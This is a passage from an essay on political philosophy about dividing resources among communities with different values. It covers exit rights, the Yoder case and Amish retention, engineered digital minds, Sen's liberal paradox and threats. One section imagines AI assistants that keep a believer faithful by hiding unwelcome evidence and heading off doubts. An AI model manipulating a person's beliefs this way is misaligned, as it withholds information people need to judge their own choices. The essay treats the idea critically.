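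If the community keeps a departing member's whole share, it has a financial reason to expel people. When ten members jointly own $1 million and expel one, each remaining member's share rises from $100,000 to about $111,000. One compromise would let people permanently commit part of their share to the community, while the rest stays theirs even if they sign an agreement giving it up. A larger protected part makes leaving easier but gives the community less to rely on.

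### Somewhere to go

People who can afford to leave still need a place that will take them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone a right to leave any country and to return to their own, but no general right to settle in another. In 1939 Germany allowed more than 900 passengers, nearly all of them Jewish refugees, to sail for Cuba on the *St. Louis*. Cuba turned most of them away, and the United States and Canada would not take them either. The ship returned to Europe, where 254 of its passengers later died in the Holocaust.

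Communities in Nozick's framework may also refuse newcomers, so everyone could be free to leave but have no other community that would admit them. Kukathas recognized this problem in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), where he wrote that a right to leave is credible only if a wider society is open to people who leave their group. In a world of only closed kinship groups, a dissident would have to conform or live alone.

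Alexander's solution is a capital that admits everyone. This could help even people who never move there, since a better alternative forces a community to treat its members better, as it did for Mira. Suppose Hana would lose 5 units by moving, and the central government raises the value of life in the capital from 20 to 30. Her community must then offer her at least 25 to keep her, up from 15.

The capital gives much less protection to someone who would hate living there. Any city must have some law on marriage, alcohol and what shops may sell on holy days, though Alexander describes the capital as inoffensive and neutral. If Hana is devout and the capital is worth only 5 to her, the value of her life in her community can fall to 5 before she gains by moving. She would be safer if another devout community treated its members well and had room for her.

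A city that cannot refuse anyone would also take in many people whom other communities reject, such as those who need expensive care or have a history of violence. If general taxes pay for this, a community that drives out its sick members passes the cost of their care to everyone else. On Barry's principle, the central government could charge that community for their care.

Alexander himself doubts that a right to leave is enough. He observes that the people who leave their countries are mostly very poor refugees with nothing to lose or very rich people who can live anywhere, while everyone else stays because of their property, friends, family and jobs. A free ticket to the capital would not compensate them for leaving these behind.

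### Asking an AI to keep you faithful

People might also ask AI to keep them from ever wanting to leave. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, raised this possibility in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*. Once AI assistants reliably do what their users want, believers could tell them "keep me faithful", partly to prove their loyalty to one another.

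One participant expected few people to do this, because it would take someone both orthodox and unusually strategic about advanced AI. Someone replied that giving an assistant an instruction takes no strategy, and that among billions of believers somebody would try it as soon as it worked. Others would then copy them or compete to seem just as devout. The optimist also thought even people who enforced their own faith would create beautiful and surprising ways of life over a billion years. Another participant said dogmatic settlers would be unlikely to keep the same doctrine for more than a couple of thousand years. A critic expected faith to last much longer, since many fundamentalists learn never to put themselves in a position to question it.

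How long a faith lasts depends largely on how well the assistants work. If each believer has a constant 1% chance of losing their faith each year, and nobody regains a lost faith, about 37% will still believe after a century and practically none after 10,000 years. If an assistant cuts the yearly chance to one in 100,000, about 90% will still believe after 10,000 years, but almost none after a million. So even an imperfect assistant could preserve a faith for far longer than a couple of thousand years, but it would have to be nearly perfect to preserve one for a billion.

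Adults bind their future selves in ways that most people accept. Problem gamblers ask casinos to ban them. The economist Thomas Schelling described a Denver clinic where people addicted to cocaine could leave a letter confessing their drug use, which the clinic would send if they failed a drug test. A doctor might address the letter to the medical licensing board. Someone who regards religious doubt as a temptation could likewise see an AI guardian as a way to bind their future self. However, John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people may not sell themselves into slavery, because the reason for respecting their choice is their freedom, which the sale would end.

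An assistant could keep someone faithful without stopping them from leaving, by hiding unwelcome evidence and answering each doubt before it grew, so that the person never wanted to go. On Kukathas's account this person is still free, because preferences don't affect freedom. Okin's objection is also weaker here than for girls raised to be dependent, because the believer chose this protection as an adult. But the assistant would withhold the information the believer needs to judge later whether that choice was a mistake, whereas the gambler knows what gambling is like and can judge the ban. The assistant would also block the reflection that idealized values depend on. If fuller information would lead the believer out of the faith, a partition based on idealized values would give control of the believer's share to someone the believer regards as an apostate.

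Participants in the discussion suggested two safeguards. The first is a universal rule against permanent commitments by people who don't have some awareness of what they would be giving up. The second, offered as a one-sentence summary of extrapolated volition, is that people get a warning whenever they would certainly later wish they had been given one. The first would help people when they initially commit themselves, but not someone whose needs change three centuries later. The second would fail if the assistant succeeded in protecting a believer's faith, because someone who never loses their faith never wishes for the warning. Commitments could expire every twenty years unless people renewed them, but a believer deciding whether to renew would have spent those twenty years hearing only what the assistant let through.

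## Children and others born into a community

Children do not choose the community they are born into, whereas a believer who asks an AI to protect their faith has at least chosen that faith as an adult. The people who raise children also influence what those children will later want. Young children cannot leave on their own, and by the time they are old enough, their upbringing may have left them unwilling or unable to.

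### The Amish and the school-leaving age

The U.S. Supreme Court faced this problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three fathers, two of them Old Order Amish and one from a related Mennonite church, kept their children, aged 14 or 15, at home after the eighth grade. A county court fined each of them $5.

The Amish are a Christian group who live apart from modern society. They wanted their children to learn reading, writing and arithmetic, but objected that high school taught competition and worldly success. They also objected that it took teenagers away when they should be learning farm work and preparing for adult baptism, which commits a person to the church's rules. An expert on the Amish testified that enforcing the school attendance law would eventually destroy their community.

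The Court ruled for the fathers. It held that only a state interest of the highest order could override religious freedom, and that a year or two of high school would add little for children who were already learning to support themselves. Wisconsin argued that some of the children would leave the Amish and need the extra schooling. The majority called this "highly speculative" and said there was no specific evidence of how many left. But Justice White, who voted with the majority, pointed to trial testimony that many did, and Justice Douglas cited reports that 30% had left one Pennsylvania church and up to 50% had left elsewhere. The majority's better reply was that two more years in a state high school would themselves do much to determine a child's religion.

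Douglas partly dissented because nobody had asked two of the three children what they wanted. Only Frieda Yoder had testified, saying she left school because of her own religion. Douglas therefore agreed with the result for her father, but wanted the Wisconsin courts to hear from the other two children before excusing their fathers. He argued that the case put the children's futures at risk, not their parents', and that a 14-year-old's moral judgement is close to an adult's. The majority answered that nobody had accused the parents of keeping the children out of school against the children's will, and it did not decide how to handle such a case. Hearing from the children might not reveal much, since a child whose answer could lead to a father's conviction is under pressure to agree with him.

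The ruling would protect few of the communities in a partition. The U.S. Supreme Court said that someone who rejected modern society for philosophical reasons, as Henry Thoreau did at Walden Pond, would not qualify, so Daniel's nature lovers could not rely on it. The Court also assumed that Amish children were training for farm life. In 1965, 71% of the men in the large Amish settlement around Holmes County, Ohio, worked in farming. Amish America's *6 Things You Probably Didn't Know About Ohio's Largest Amish Community* reports that only 11.4% of household heads who listed an occupation in the 2025 directory worked in farming. A third of the men now work in carpentry and construction, which they evidently learned without high school.

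### The right to an open future

In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have "rights in trust", which they cannot exercise yet but adults can violate in advance. A five-year-old cannot choose a career, but parents who never let her learn to read will have ruled out most careers before she is old enough to choose one. Feinberg concluded that parents should send children into adulthood with as many opportunities as possible. Others have since applied the idea to medicine. For example, *The child's right to an open future* (2013) considers whether such a right rules out circumcising boys for non-medical reasons.

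In *Two Concepts of Liberalism* (1995), the political theorist William Galston defended parents, arguing that a liberal state should protect people who live differently and not try to make everyone examine their way of life and choose it for themselves. For many parents, raising children in their faith is part of practising it. A state that requires every school to encourage independent choice favours communities that already value independence.

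Galston still limited parents' control. He thought people must know that alternatives exist, be able to assess them, be free of brainwashing, and have the skills to take part in some other way of life. He and Feinberg therefore disagree mainly about how much more a child is owed. Suppose a girl leaves school at 14 knowing enough to find work as a cleaner in the next town. She may meet Galston's conditions, but Feinberg would also consider the careers in medicine and physics that are now much harder for her to enter.

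No upbringing can keep every option open. A child who practises the violin for four hours a day cannot spend those hours on gymnastics, and both usually require an early start. Nobody can grow up both inside a religion and outside it. An ordinary American childhood seems to close off Amish life almost completely. The sociologist Cory Anderson told Penn State that researchers had found only 154 people who joined the Amish from outside over the past 70 or 80 years, whereas about 15% of people born Amish leave. Most Americans have never wanted to join, but *Reviving the Demographic Study of the Amish* (Colyer, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) reports that many outsiders consider it and few manage to adjust.

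Keeping options open can also have a drawback. The philosopher Claudia Mills has argued that a child who samples many activities and beliefs may never come to know any of them well.

Feinberg's supporters can reply that children need a reasonable range of options, not every option. Someone must then decide which options matter, and counting them doesn't help, because a child who cannot read has lost more than one who cannot become any of a hundred kinds of banker. Millum, in *No right to an open future*, argues that children have no distinctive right to an open future, and that the valid claims made in its name rest on children's interests or their other rights. On this view, leaving a girl illiterate is wrong because reading would be good for her whatever life she chose. This strongly supports teaching children to read, which the Amish also want. It is less useful for deciding about high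 school, since parents who disagree about the good life will also disagree about whether two more years of high school are good for a child.

### Why most Amish children stay

Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth* estimates that 85% or more of Amish young people typically join the church. Stricter groups keep more of their children. In Ohio in 2005, the very conservative Andy Weaver Amish kept 97%, the Old Order 86% and the more liberal New Order 60% (Hickey 2011, *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish*).

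The proportion of children who leave the Amish has fallen. Greksa and Korbin (2002), in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, used a 1993 directory to trace the adult children of families in the Geauga settlement in Ohio. About 31% of those born between 1928 and 1937 had left, compared with 5% of those born between 1958 and 1967. The *Yoder* ruling can't explain most of this decline, because only 11% of those born between 1948 and 1957 had left, and all of them had turned 14 before the ruling.

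Amish children have some opportunity to choose whether to stay, but these numbers do not prove that they choose freely. From about the age of 16, they go through a period of "running around", when neither their parents nor the church supervises them, though they usually spend it with other Amish teenagers. Those who leave before baptism avoid the shunning imposed on members who leave later, but they still lose some contact with their families. Hickey reports that the stricter groups teach their children that leaving leads to hell. Amish schooling also prepares children poorly for many jobs outside, but nobody can tell how much this affects their choice, because there is no comparison group of Amish children who went to high school.

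The fall in departures also has more than one explanation. Between 1973 and 1993, the share of Geauga men who farmed dropped from 31% to 17%, and more of the men worked alongside outsiders. Greksa and Korbin suggest that young people can now compare the two ways of life better and that most prefer their own. Hickey thinks leaving has become harder because jobs outside the community increasingly require education they don't have.

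A high rate of leaving also would not prove that children were free to choose, since they might be escaping mistreatment or moving to a community much like their own. MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* reports that about half the children of the most progressive Amish leave, and cites a researcher's explanation that they can move to similar churches that allow cars.

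In Geauga, at least one younger sibling left in 60% of families where the eldest child had left, compared with 15% of families where the eldest had stayed. An older sister who has settled outside can offer a place to stay and show that it is possible to manage outside. If that explains the difference, some of the people who stayed would have left with the same help. But an unhappy home could also drive out several children without any of them helping the others.

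Communities that keep their children grow faster, whatever the reason the children stay. According to Amish America, women in the Dan church (the Andy Weaver Amish) have 7.8 children on average, compared with 5.8 in the New Order. At the 2005 retention rates, about 7.6 of a couple's children would stay in the Dan church, and about 3.5 in the New Order. Nozick's filter would therefore favour the stricter group even if many of its children stayed because of fear.

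### What outsiders may teach

Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that children must somehow learn about the range of alternatives in the world. But he added that their home community might think it important to keep them from hearing about a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. He did not say how to resolve the conflict.

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, Alexander imagines conservative Christians whose daughter turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She may not know that she can leave, or may feel that asking to go would betray her family. In his proposed solution, UniGov enforces strict laws on raising children and sends a representative to teach every child a compulsory class. The class describes the other communities, presents a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world", and tells children where to hand in a request to leave.

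This would help a teenager who already had doubts more than a child whose parents had taught her to distrust the teacher. A nine-year-old who asked to leave would also need someone to raise her, and Alexander gives no minimum age for leaving.

Any single age would be too low for some children and too high for others. A partition could instead set different ages for different decisions. A 12-year-old might have the right to a private hearing, a 14-year-old the right to attend an outside school, and a 16-year-old the right to move away. Another rule might bar anyone under 25 from permanently committing their share of resources to the community. Parents could still teach their faith, but they could not obtain a binding commitment before their child had seen much of life outside the community.

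Deciding what a neutral class would contain is harder. Alexander's list of communities always starts with UniGov's capital, which devout parents could reasonably see as an advertisement for secular life. In *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* (1987), Christian parents in Tennessee objected to school readers that exposed their children to other beliefs. A federal appeals court ruled against them because the school did not require pupils to believe what they read. But the parents were right that exposure can change what children believe, and Alexander's class would be pointless if it couldn't.

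No curriculum can therefore be neutral in its effects, but some are fairer than others. Each community could write its own description, with a reply from former members, and pupils could study what people believe without having to say who is right. UniGov would still have to decide whether to teach some claims, such as the age of the Earth, as fact or as opinion. A narrower curriculum of literacy, arithmetic, a shared language and instructions for leaving would give UniGov less power to abuse.

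Pennsylvania had reached a compromise with the Amish before *Yoder*. Amish teenagers did farm and household work and spent three hours a week at a vocational school, where an Amish teacher taught them English, mathematics, health and social studies. The fathers' lawyer suggested that Wisconsin adopt a similar plan, but the state superintendent rejected it as inferior to ordinary schooling. Such a plan gives children useful skills, but an Amish teacher is unlikely to tell them much about how to leave the community.

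### Minds made to agree

Parents cannot fully control what their children will want, but the owner of a share might have much more control over what digital people (conscious minds that run on computers) want. If creators could choose their preferences, a community could fill its territory with people who loved its rules and never wanted to leave. Nozick bans imagining companions who are bound to want to stay. A similar rule would be hard to write for real communities, because nearly all parents try to pass on some of their values.

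In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman argue that an AI capable of informed consent should not be made to work without it. But they don't think consent is enough to protect such a mind, especially if somebody engineered it to consent. They also warn that one unusually compliant mind could copy itself until there was an enormous exploited underclass.

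The philosopher Steve Petersen argues in *Designing People to Serve* (2012) that it need not be wrong to create a person who wants to do a particular job. Such a person may have a good life by their own standards, and they had no earlier wishes for the designer to override. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza disagree in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). They imagine a conscious spacecraft whose designers made it want to die on a scientific mission to the Sun. They argue that anyone who creates a mind with human-like abilities should give it proper self-respect and the freedom to explore other values, including ones its creator rejects.

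Consent is normally some evidence that an arrangement is good for the person who accepts it. Suppose 90% of ordinary newcomers would agree to stay in a good community and 30% would agree to stay in a bad one. A newcomer's agreement is then three times as likely if the community is good. If a mind would agree to stay in either kind of community, its agreement provides no evidence about which kind it is in. Its life might still be excellent, but an inspector would need other evidence to establish that.

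Consent also matters because people have authority over their own lives. Petersen's position is stronger on this point, since nobody chooses the preferences they start with. Feinberg faced this difficulty with children, because their upbringing helps create the adult whose freedom he wanted to protect. He answered that parents should develop a child's natural abilities and inclinations rather than work against them. But if a creator chose all of a mind's inclinations, that mind has no independent inclinations for its upbringing to respect.

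Relying on a created mind's idealized values does not solve the problem, because its creator selected the values and habits of reasoning with which it would begin its reflection. Two creators could make minds that thought carefully for a thousand years and then endorsed opposite communities. Freedom to explore other values would help only if the creator had not also determined where the exploration would lead.

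A partition could allow creators to give minds general traits such as kindness or curiosity, but forbid them to build in loyalty to a particular community. Communities that obeyed would lose some of the people they created, as the Amish lose some of the children they raise. Those that cheated would keep everyone and could soon outnumber the rest, so enforcing the rule would require inspecting the minds in every territory.

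## Objections to what happens in other people's territory

Inspecting the minds in somebody else's territory gives outsiders a say in what happens there. Under a partition, outsiders normally have no say, which suits people whose values concern only their own lives. Someone who wants a galaxy full of gardens can get everything they want from an equal share of the universe. But Daniel wants people to leave stars alone everywhere. If he is one of eight billion people with equal shares and all the others use their stars, he gets one eight-billionth of what he wants.

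Daniel's preference is nosy because it is about what Ruth does in her own territory, even though he has no wish to run her life. A partition could satisfy him fully only by giving him control over everyone's stars, which would leave nobody else in control of their own share.

### The prude, the lewd and the book

The economist Amartya Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that this kind of conflict can arise in any society that protects even a little individual freedom. In his example, two people, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel long banned in Britain as obscene. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

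| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each man may decide whether he reads the book. Prude prefers nobody reading it to reading it himself, so society must rank "nobody" above "Prude". Lewd prefers reading it to nobody reading it, so society must rank "Lewd" above "nobody". But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so society must also rank "Prude" above "Lewd". These rankings form a cycle, as the economics website Econlib points out, so whatever society chooses, it ranks another option higher.

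Sen's theorem shows that no method of turning individual preferences into a social choice can meet three conditions at once. The method must work whatever people prefer. It must rank one option above another whenever everyone does (the Pareto principle). And it must give at least two people the final say on at least one personal matter each, such as whether to sleep on their back or their stomach.

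The same conflict can arise between two territories. Suppose Ruth owns a dim star with beautiful planets, and Daniel owns a bright star with little around it. Ruth values using her own star at 1 unit and using Daniel's at 10, because his has more energy. Daniel values keeping his own star wild at 1 unit and keeping Ruth's wild at 10.

| Ruth's star | Daniel's star | Value to Ruth | Value to Daniel |
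|---|---|---|---|
| Used | Wild | 1 | 1 |
| Wild | Used | 10 | 10 |
| Used | Used | 11 | 0 |
| Wild | Wild | 0 | 11 |

Ruth gains 1 unit by using her star and Daniel gains 1 unit by keeping his wild, whatever the other does. If each controls only their own star, they end up with 1 unit each when they could have had 10.

They could fix this by swapping stars, which is ordinary trade. But Daniel would still want Ruth to leave her new star alone, and she would still think he was wasting his. If the two stars had been alike, swapping them wouldn't have helped either person.

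### Ways out of the paradox

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people can waive a right when using it would backfire. Prude has a right to refuse the book, but if he does, Lewd will read it, which is what Prude wants least. So Prude waives his right and reads it, and both men prefer this to Lewd reading it. They don't need a contract if Prude chooses first, because there is only one copy. Ruth and Daniel would need a contract, since each gains by breaking an informal agreement.

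Sen later objected that somebody would have to enforce such contracts. Making sure Prude really reads the book, and doesn't just turn the pages, would intrude a good deal on his private life. Similarly, if Ruth kept her star and promised to leave it wild, Daniel would need to inspect it for as long as the agreement lasted.

Nozick argued that the paradox comes from mistakenly treating a right as a rule for how society ranks whole outcomes. In his view, a right lets a person settle one feature of the world, and any social choice then has to work with what is left. Erasmo reviews two debates about Sen's theorem in *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal*, and the economist James Buchanan made a similar argument in the second. This account describes a partition well, since Ruth decides how to use her star and nobody asks how society ranks the uses. It removes the contradiction, but Ruth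 and Daniel still get 1 unit each unless they make a deal.

Giving each territory control over its own affairs doesn't always produce a settled outcome. Gibbard imagined a conformist, who wants to match the other person, and a nonconformist, who wants to differ. Similarly, if one territory wants to use the same calendar as its neighbour, and the neighbour wants their calendars to differ, one of them will want to switch whichever calendars they choose.

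Julian Blau noticed in 1975 that Prude and Lewd each care more about the other's reading than about their own. Lewd most wants Prude to read the book, would next prefer to read it himself, and least wants it to go unread. Blau called such preferences meddlesome and showed that, with two people, the paradox arises only if both have them. A society could therefore avoid the paradox by discounting meddlesome preferences.

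Under Blau's test, Ruth and Daniel are both meddlesome, because each values what happens to the other's star ten times as much as what happens to their own. But Ruth cares more about Daniel's star only because it has more energy to turn into happy lives. Anyone with impartial values will care more about something large in another territory than about something small in their own, so the test would discount many altruists as well as meddlers.

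Sen concluded that people who value liberty may have to give up the Pareto principle. He also thought that liberty might depend less on rules for social choice than on people learning to respect one another's personal choices. In a 1976 article, he distinguished between having a preference and wanting it to count. Lewd might still wish Prude would read the book, but consider Prude's reading none of his business. One such person is enough to break the cycle, because there is no longer a unanimous preference to follow. Daniel would find this attitude harder to adopt, since he thinks Ruth is destroying something valuable, not just showing bad taste.

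### Should nosy preferences count?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave an influential argument for leaving nosy preferences out. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished personal preferences, which are about what you get yourself, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Forty people would use the pool, fifty would use the theatre, and another twenty would use neither but vote for the pool because they admire athletes. The pool wins by 60 votes to 50. Dworkin argued that counting the admirers' votes is a form of double counting, because the swimmers benefit from other people's preferences as well as their own. The unfairness is more obvious if the twenty vote against the theatre because they despise actors.

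The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that nobody in such a vote counts twice. Each admirer has one wish, like everyone else, and ignoring it would count that person for less.

Dworkin's conclusion is easier to defend in a very large society, even if Hart is right about double counting. Suppose a way of life is worth 1,000 units to the only person who follows it, and each of eight billion other people dislikes it by a millionth of a unit. Their objections total 8,000 units, so a rule that summed all preferences would ban it. Such a rule could ban almost any unusual way of life, even though no single objector cares enough to notice.

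The economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower filter in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), which excludes antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. In his view, utilitarians try to satisfy other people's preferences out of goodwill, and goodwill towards one person is no reason to help them hurt another. His filter would exclude a preference for creating a hell for everyone else, but it would allow Daniel's preference. However, people can do great harm without malice. The filter would also allow the preference of an owner who ran billions of miserable digital minds because they were an efficient way to do useful calculations.

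A wish that nobody anywhere suffers torture is also an external preference, so a rule that ignored all external preferences would ignore it. Dworkin could reply that the victim's own preference not to be tortured is personal, and is reason enough to forbid torture without counting anyone else's horror. This reply works when the victim has a recognized voice. But an animal, or a digital mind that its owner created, may need outsiders to speak for it, and they would be acting on an external preference.

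So any filter has to separate concern for victims from distaste for other people's choices. One test is whether anyone would still have a complaint if the objectors didn't exist. A torture victim would still mind being in pain, but nobody except Prude minds Lewd reading the book.

Daniel's objection fails the test because a star cannot mind what happens to it. Ruth's complaint about Daniel's wild stars also fails, since the happy people who might have lived there don't exist. Both could reply that the test assumes, without argument, that nothing matters unless it matters to somebody who exists.

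People would also have to agree on who can be a victim. Many opponents of abortion believe they are protecting a child, while many supporters of abortion rights believe strangers are telling women how to live. Both sides could apply the test honestly and get opposite answers.

### Floor rules

Floor rules are the few rules that bind every territory, so they give legal force to some objections and not others. The universal rights in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* include bans on slavery and torture. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* rejects the scenario's treatment of wealth but strongly supports these rights, and suggests that the rights could also forbid people from forcibly making their offspring share their values.

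Agreeing to ban torture is easier than defining it. The scenario's supplement on space governance says that even advanced AIs might need to think hard about the exact boundaries, including what makes an experience negative and whether it matters that the experience is necessary for a very good life. Few people would want to ban the pain of running a marathon or the grief of losing a spouse after a long marriage. But an owner could use the same reasoning to defend keeping a mind in constant despair, by claiming that it needs the despair to write poetry.

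Suffering could also be a by-product. A computer that predicts how a frightened person will behave might use a model so detailed that the model itself feels fear. Banning such models could make predictions worse, and an inspector would need to know which computations are conscious to enforce the ban.

A ban on only the worst experiences would permit a great deal of suffering. If the ban covered only torture, defined as anything below −100 on some scale of welfare, an owner could create a billion lives at −99 without breaking it. But a ban on all serious suffering would prohibit too much. If Daniel's territory included planets with wild animals, some animals would starve and others would be eaten alive, so he might have to intervene in nature.

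One reader of *AI 2040* asked why AIs that could define torture should stop there. The reader argued that they could probably solve most other moral problems soon afterwards, so people could ask them what the ideal civilization would be before negotiating a division of space. A team member replied that the AIs might well be able to do this, and that people should mostly rely on them by then. The scenario describes particular rules to show what a solution might look like. The team member also conceded that making AIs this good at philosophy could be very difficult.

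Even AIs that were excellent philosophers might not remove the need for a partition, because Ruth and Daniel's disagreement is not about facts.

Another critic thinks banning slavery and torture is far from enough. A dogmatic society could obey both bans while teaching everyone the same false doctrine and discouraging anything new. Life there might be pleasant, but the critic would still count it as an enormous loss compared with what people could have done with the same galaxies. Supporters of a broad division reply, as they do to the worry about fanatics, that live-and-let-live has worked better than fighting over whose values prevail.

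Evenly matched groups can expect more from dividing resources peacefully than from a destructive war. Suppose ten equally strong groups have linear preferences and each values only its own use of resources. A peaceful division gives each group 10% of the total. A war with one winner gives each group a 10% chance of getting whatever is left. If the war destroys a fifth of the resources, each group gets only 8% of the original total on average. A group that was sure to win would do better by fighting, unless it also cared about peace or fairness.

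Live-and-let-live has a worse record when some of the people affected have no part in the deal. The United States tried a version of it in the Kansas–Nebraska Act of 1854, which let the settlers of two new territories decide whether to allow slavery. Enslaved people had no vote, and armed supporters of both sides moved to Kansas and fought each other. By contrast, many countries abolished slave trading and slave ownership under British pressure, as Forethought notes, and few people today would say that Britain was wrong to interfere.

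People could also try to settle their disagreements before dividing anything. Some writers propose a "long reflection", in which humanity would take a long time to work out its values before making irreversible decisions. *Liberalism Forever* warns that this proposal sounds liberal in the abstract but may become illiberal in practice, for instance because somebody would have to stop people who didn't want to wait.

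### Threats

Nosy preferences also make people easier to extort. Someone who cares only about their own territory is fairly safe as long as the borders hold. But if they care about suffering everywhere, a neighbour can extort them by threatening to cause suffering inside its own borders.

In Forethought's essay on convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice does not. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. If he gives in, he loses the resources, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Bob would prefer that Alice had never existed, whereas both sides of an ordinary trade are glad to have met.

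Carrying out threats could destroy much of the value of a divided future, even if it happened rarely. Suppose people use 99.5% of all resources well and 0.5% to carry out threats, and that each unit spent on threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit used well does good. The total value is then 0.995 − 0.005 × 100 = 0.495, so the 0.5% has cancelled about half the value of the rest.

The damage from threats depends on how good and bad things add up. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that people use a small but meaningful fraction of resources to carry out threats, then estimate the prospects of a "mostly great" future under several moral views. A mostly great future is one that achieves most of the value it could have had.

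| Is there a limit to how much value good things can add? | How do bad things count? | Prospects of a mostly great future |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | In the same total, with similar weight | Likely |
| Yes | In the same total, with much more weight | Unlikely |
| Yes | In a separate total | Unlikely |
| No | With similar weight | Uncertain |
| No | With much more weight | Unlikely |

Adding up good and bad things separately creates a problem because the universe is so large. The value of good things could easily reach its limit, after which more of them would add nothing. But bad things could reach their own limit too, even if they used only a tiny fraction of all resources. If the two limits are equally large and both are reached, the future is worth nothing on balance. If there is no limit on how bad things can get, the future could be worse than nothing.

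Moorhouse and MacAskill are much more optimistic about all the views on which good things have a limit when they assume that no one carries out threats. Their conclusions therefore depend heavily on how often people would carry out threats, which nobody knows. They have not studied the question in depth, and they explain that researchers hesitate to publish on it because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

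People may rarely carry out threats, because someone who gets what they demand has no need to, and there is little point in threatening people who are known never to give in. But threats that succeed also do damage, because people with good values may be less willing to make threats and could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing.

Tobias Baumann describes one possible defence in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018). Bob could adopt a second goal, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of a certain size, and care about it as much as he does about animals. Alice would then gain just as much by threatening to make the sphere, and if she carried out that threat, no animals would suffer. This works only if she believes that Bob really cares about the sphere. Even then, he could still lose his resources.

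### Forbid, pay or ignore

When someone objects to what an owner does in their own territory, the rules of the partition can forbid the act everywhere, let the objector pay the owner not to do it, or disregard the objection.

Forbidding the act makes the most sense when it has a victim who can neither consent nor leave. A ban on torture would also protect Bob, because Alice could not credibly threaten an act that an enforcer would prevent. But the enforcer would have to know what happens in every territory, including remote galaxies. Forethought points out that news of a crime there might take millions of years to arrive.

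A majority could also abuse the power to make new bans, as Moorhouse and MacAskill warn, by outlawing things that only a minority values. Requiring 90% of shareholders to approve each ban would make this less likely, but it would also let any group with more than 10% of the votes block a ban on a cruelty it profited from.

Payment suits an objection like Daniel's better. Because he has to pay to influence Ruth, he has a reason to save his money for the stars he cares about most, and she receives compensation for leaving them alone. But paying people not to commit torture would encourage others to threaten it, and would make a victim's safety depend on whether somebody sympathetic can afford to pay.

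Ignoring an objection takes the least work, because nobody has to define an offence or inspect a territory. It is the best response to Prude, and to the billions of people who slightly dislike how others live. But people may still care about things the rules ignore. If the rules gave no weight to Bob's concern for animals, Alice could still use it to extort him.

A partition could instead ban threats directly, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that it would be stable. Threats would also be hard to tell from offers, because of what Ord calls the problem of counterfactual trust. If Ruth asked Daniel to pay her to leave a star wild, a court would have to work out whether she would have used it if he had never existed.

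Daniel might do better to negotiate before anyone owns the stars. He could ask for a rule that kept some of them wild, and accept a smaller share in return. Once other people own them, he will have to buy them one at a time, from owners who know how much he cares.

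## Law by membership instead of territory

Dividing resources by territory does little for people with different values who live on the same street and want to stay there. Some states handle this with personal law, which applies to people by religion or group membership, wherever in the state they live. For example, two neighbours in Mumbai may have to follow different inheritance laws but the same traffic laws.

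### Which laws can follow a person?

Governments that use personal law usually let religious groups decide matters of marriage, divorce and inheritance, and sometimes let them run schools. They keep one law for everyone on crime, taxes, roads and defence, partly for practical reasons. A Muslim couple and a Christian couple can marry under different laws without interfering with each other, but they can't follow different rules about which side of the road to drive on. Ruth and Daniel's dispute is more like the road example, because forbidding only Daniel's group to use stars would achieve nothing when its members don't want to use them.

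Personal law also needs a rule for families whose members belong to different groups. The state can apply the dominant group's law, give the case to a civil court, or let the couple choose. Israel gives divorces between spouses of different religions to a civil court. India's Special Marriage Act of 1954 lets a man and a woman of any religion marry under civil law.

People sometimes change groups to come under a law that favors them. Some married Hindu men in India converted to Islam so that they could take a second wife, but in 1995 the Supreme Court held that these second marriages were void. In Lebanon, some Sunni fathers who have only daughters become Shia, because Sunni law would give part of the estate to male relatives and Shia law would not. Conversion gives the convert some choice of law, but the first wife or the male relatives who lose their share have no say.

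### The Ottoman millets

The best-known historical example is the millet system of the Ottoman Empire, whose Muslim rulers governed large Christian and Jewish populations. Greek Orthodox Christians, Armenian Christians and Jews each formed a self-governing community, or millet, under a patriarch or chief rabbi. Each millet had its own schools, courts and family law. The political philosopher Will Kymlicka describes the system in an essay in Heyd's *Toleration* (1996).

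The communities were not equal. Non-Muslims paid special taxes in place of military service, had to wear distinctive clothes, needed a licence to build a church and could not seek converts. Islamic courts generally heard disputes between Muslims and non-Muslims, and gave little weight to a non-Muslim's testimony against a Muslim. Christians and Jews could also take their own disputes to Islamic courts. Some women did so because they could inherit more or divorce more easily under Islamic law, which gave church courts a reason to treat women better.

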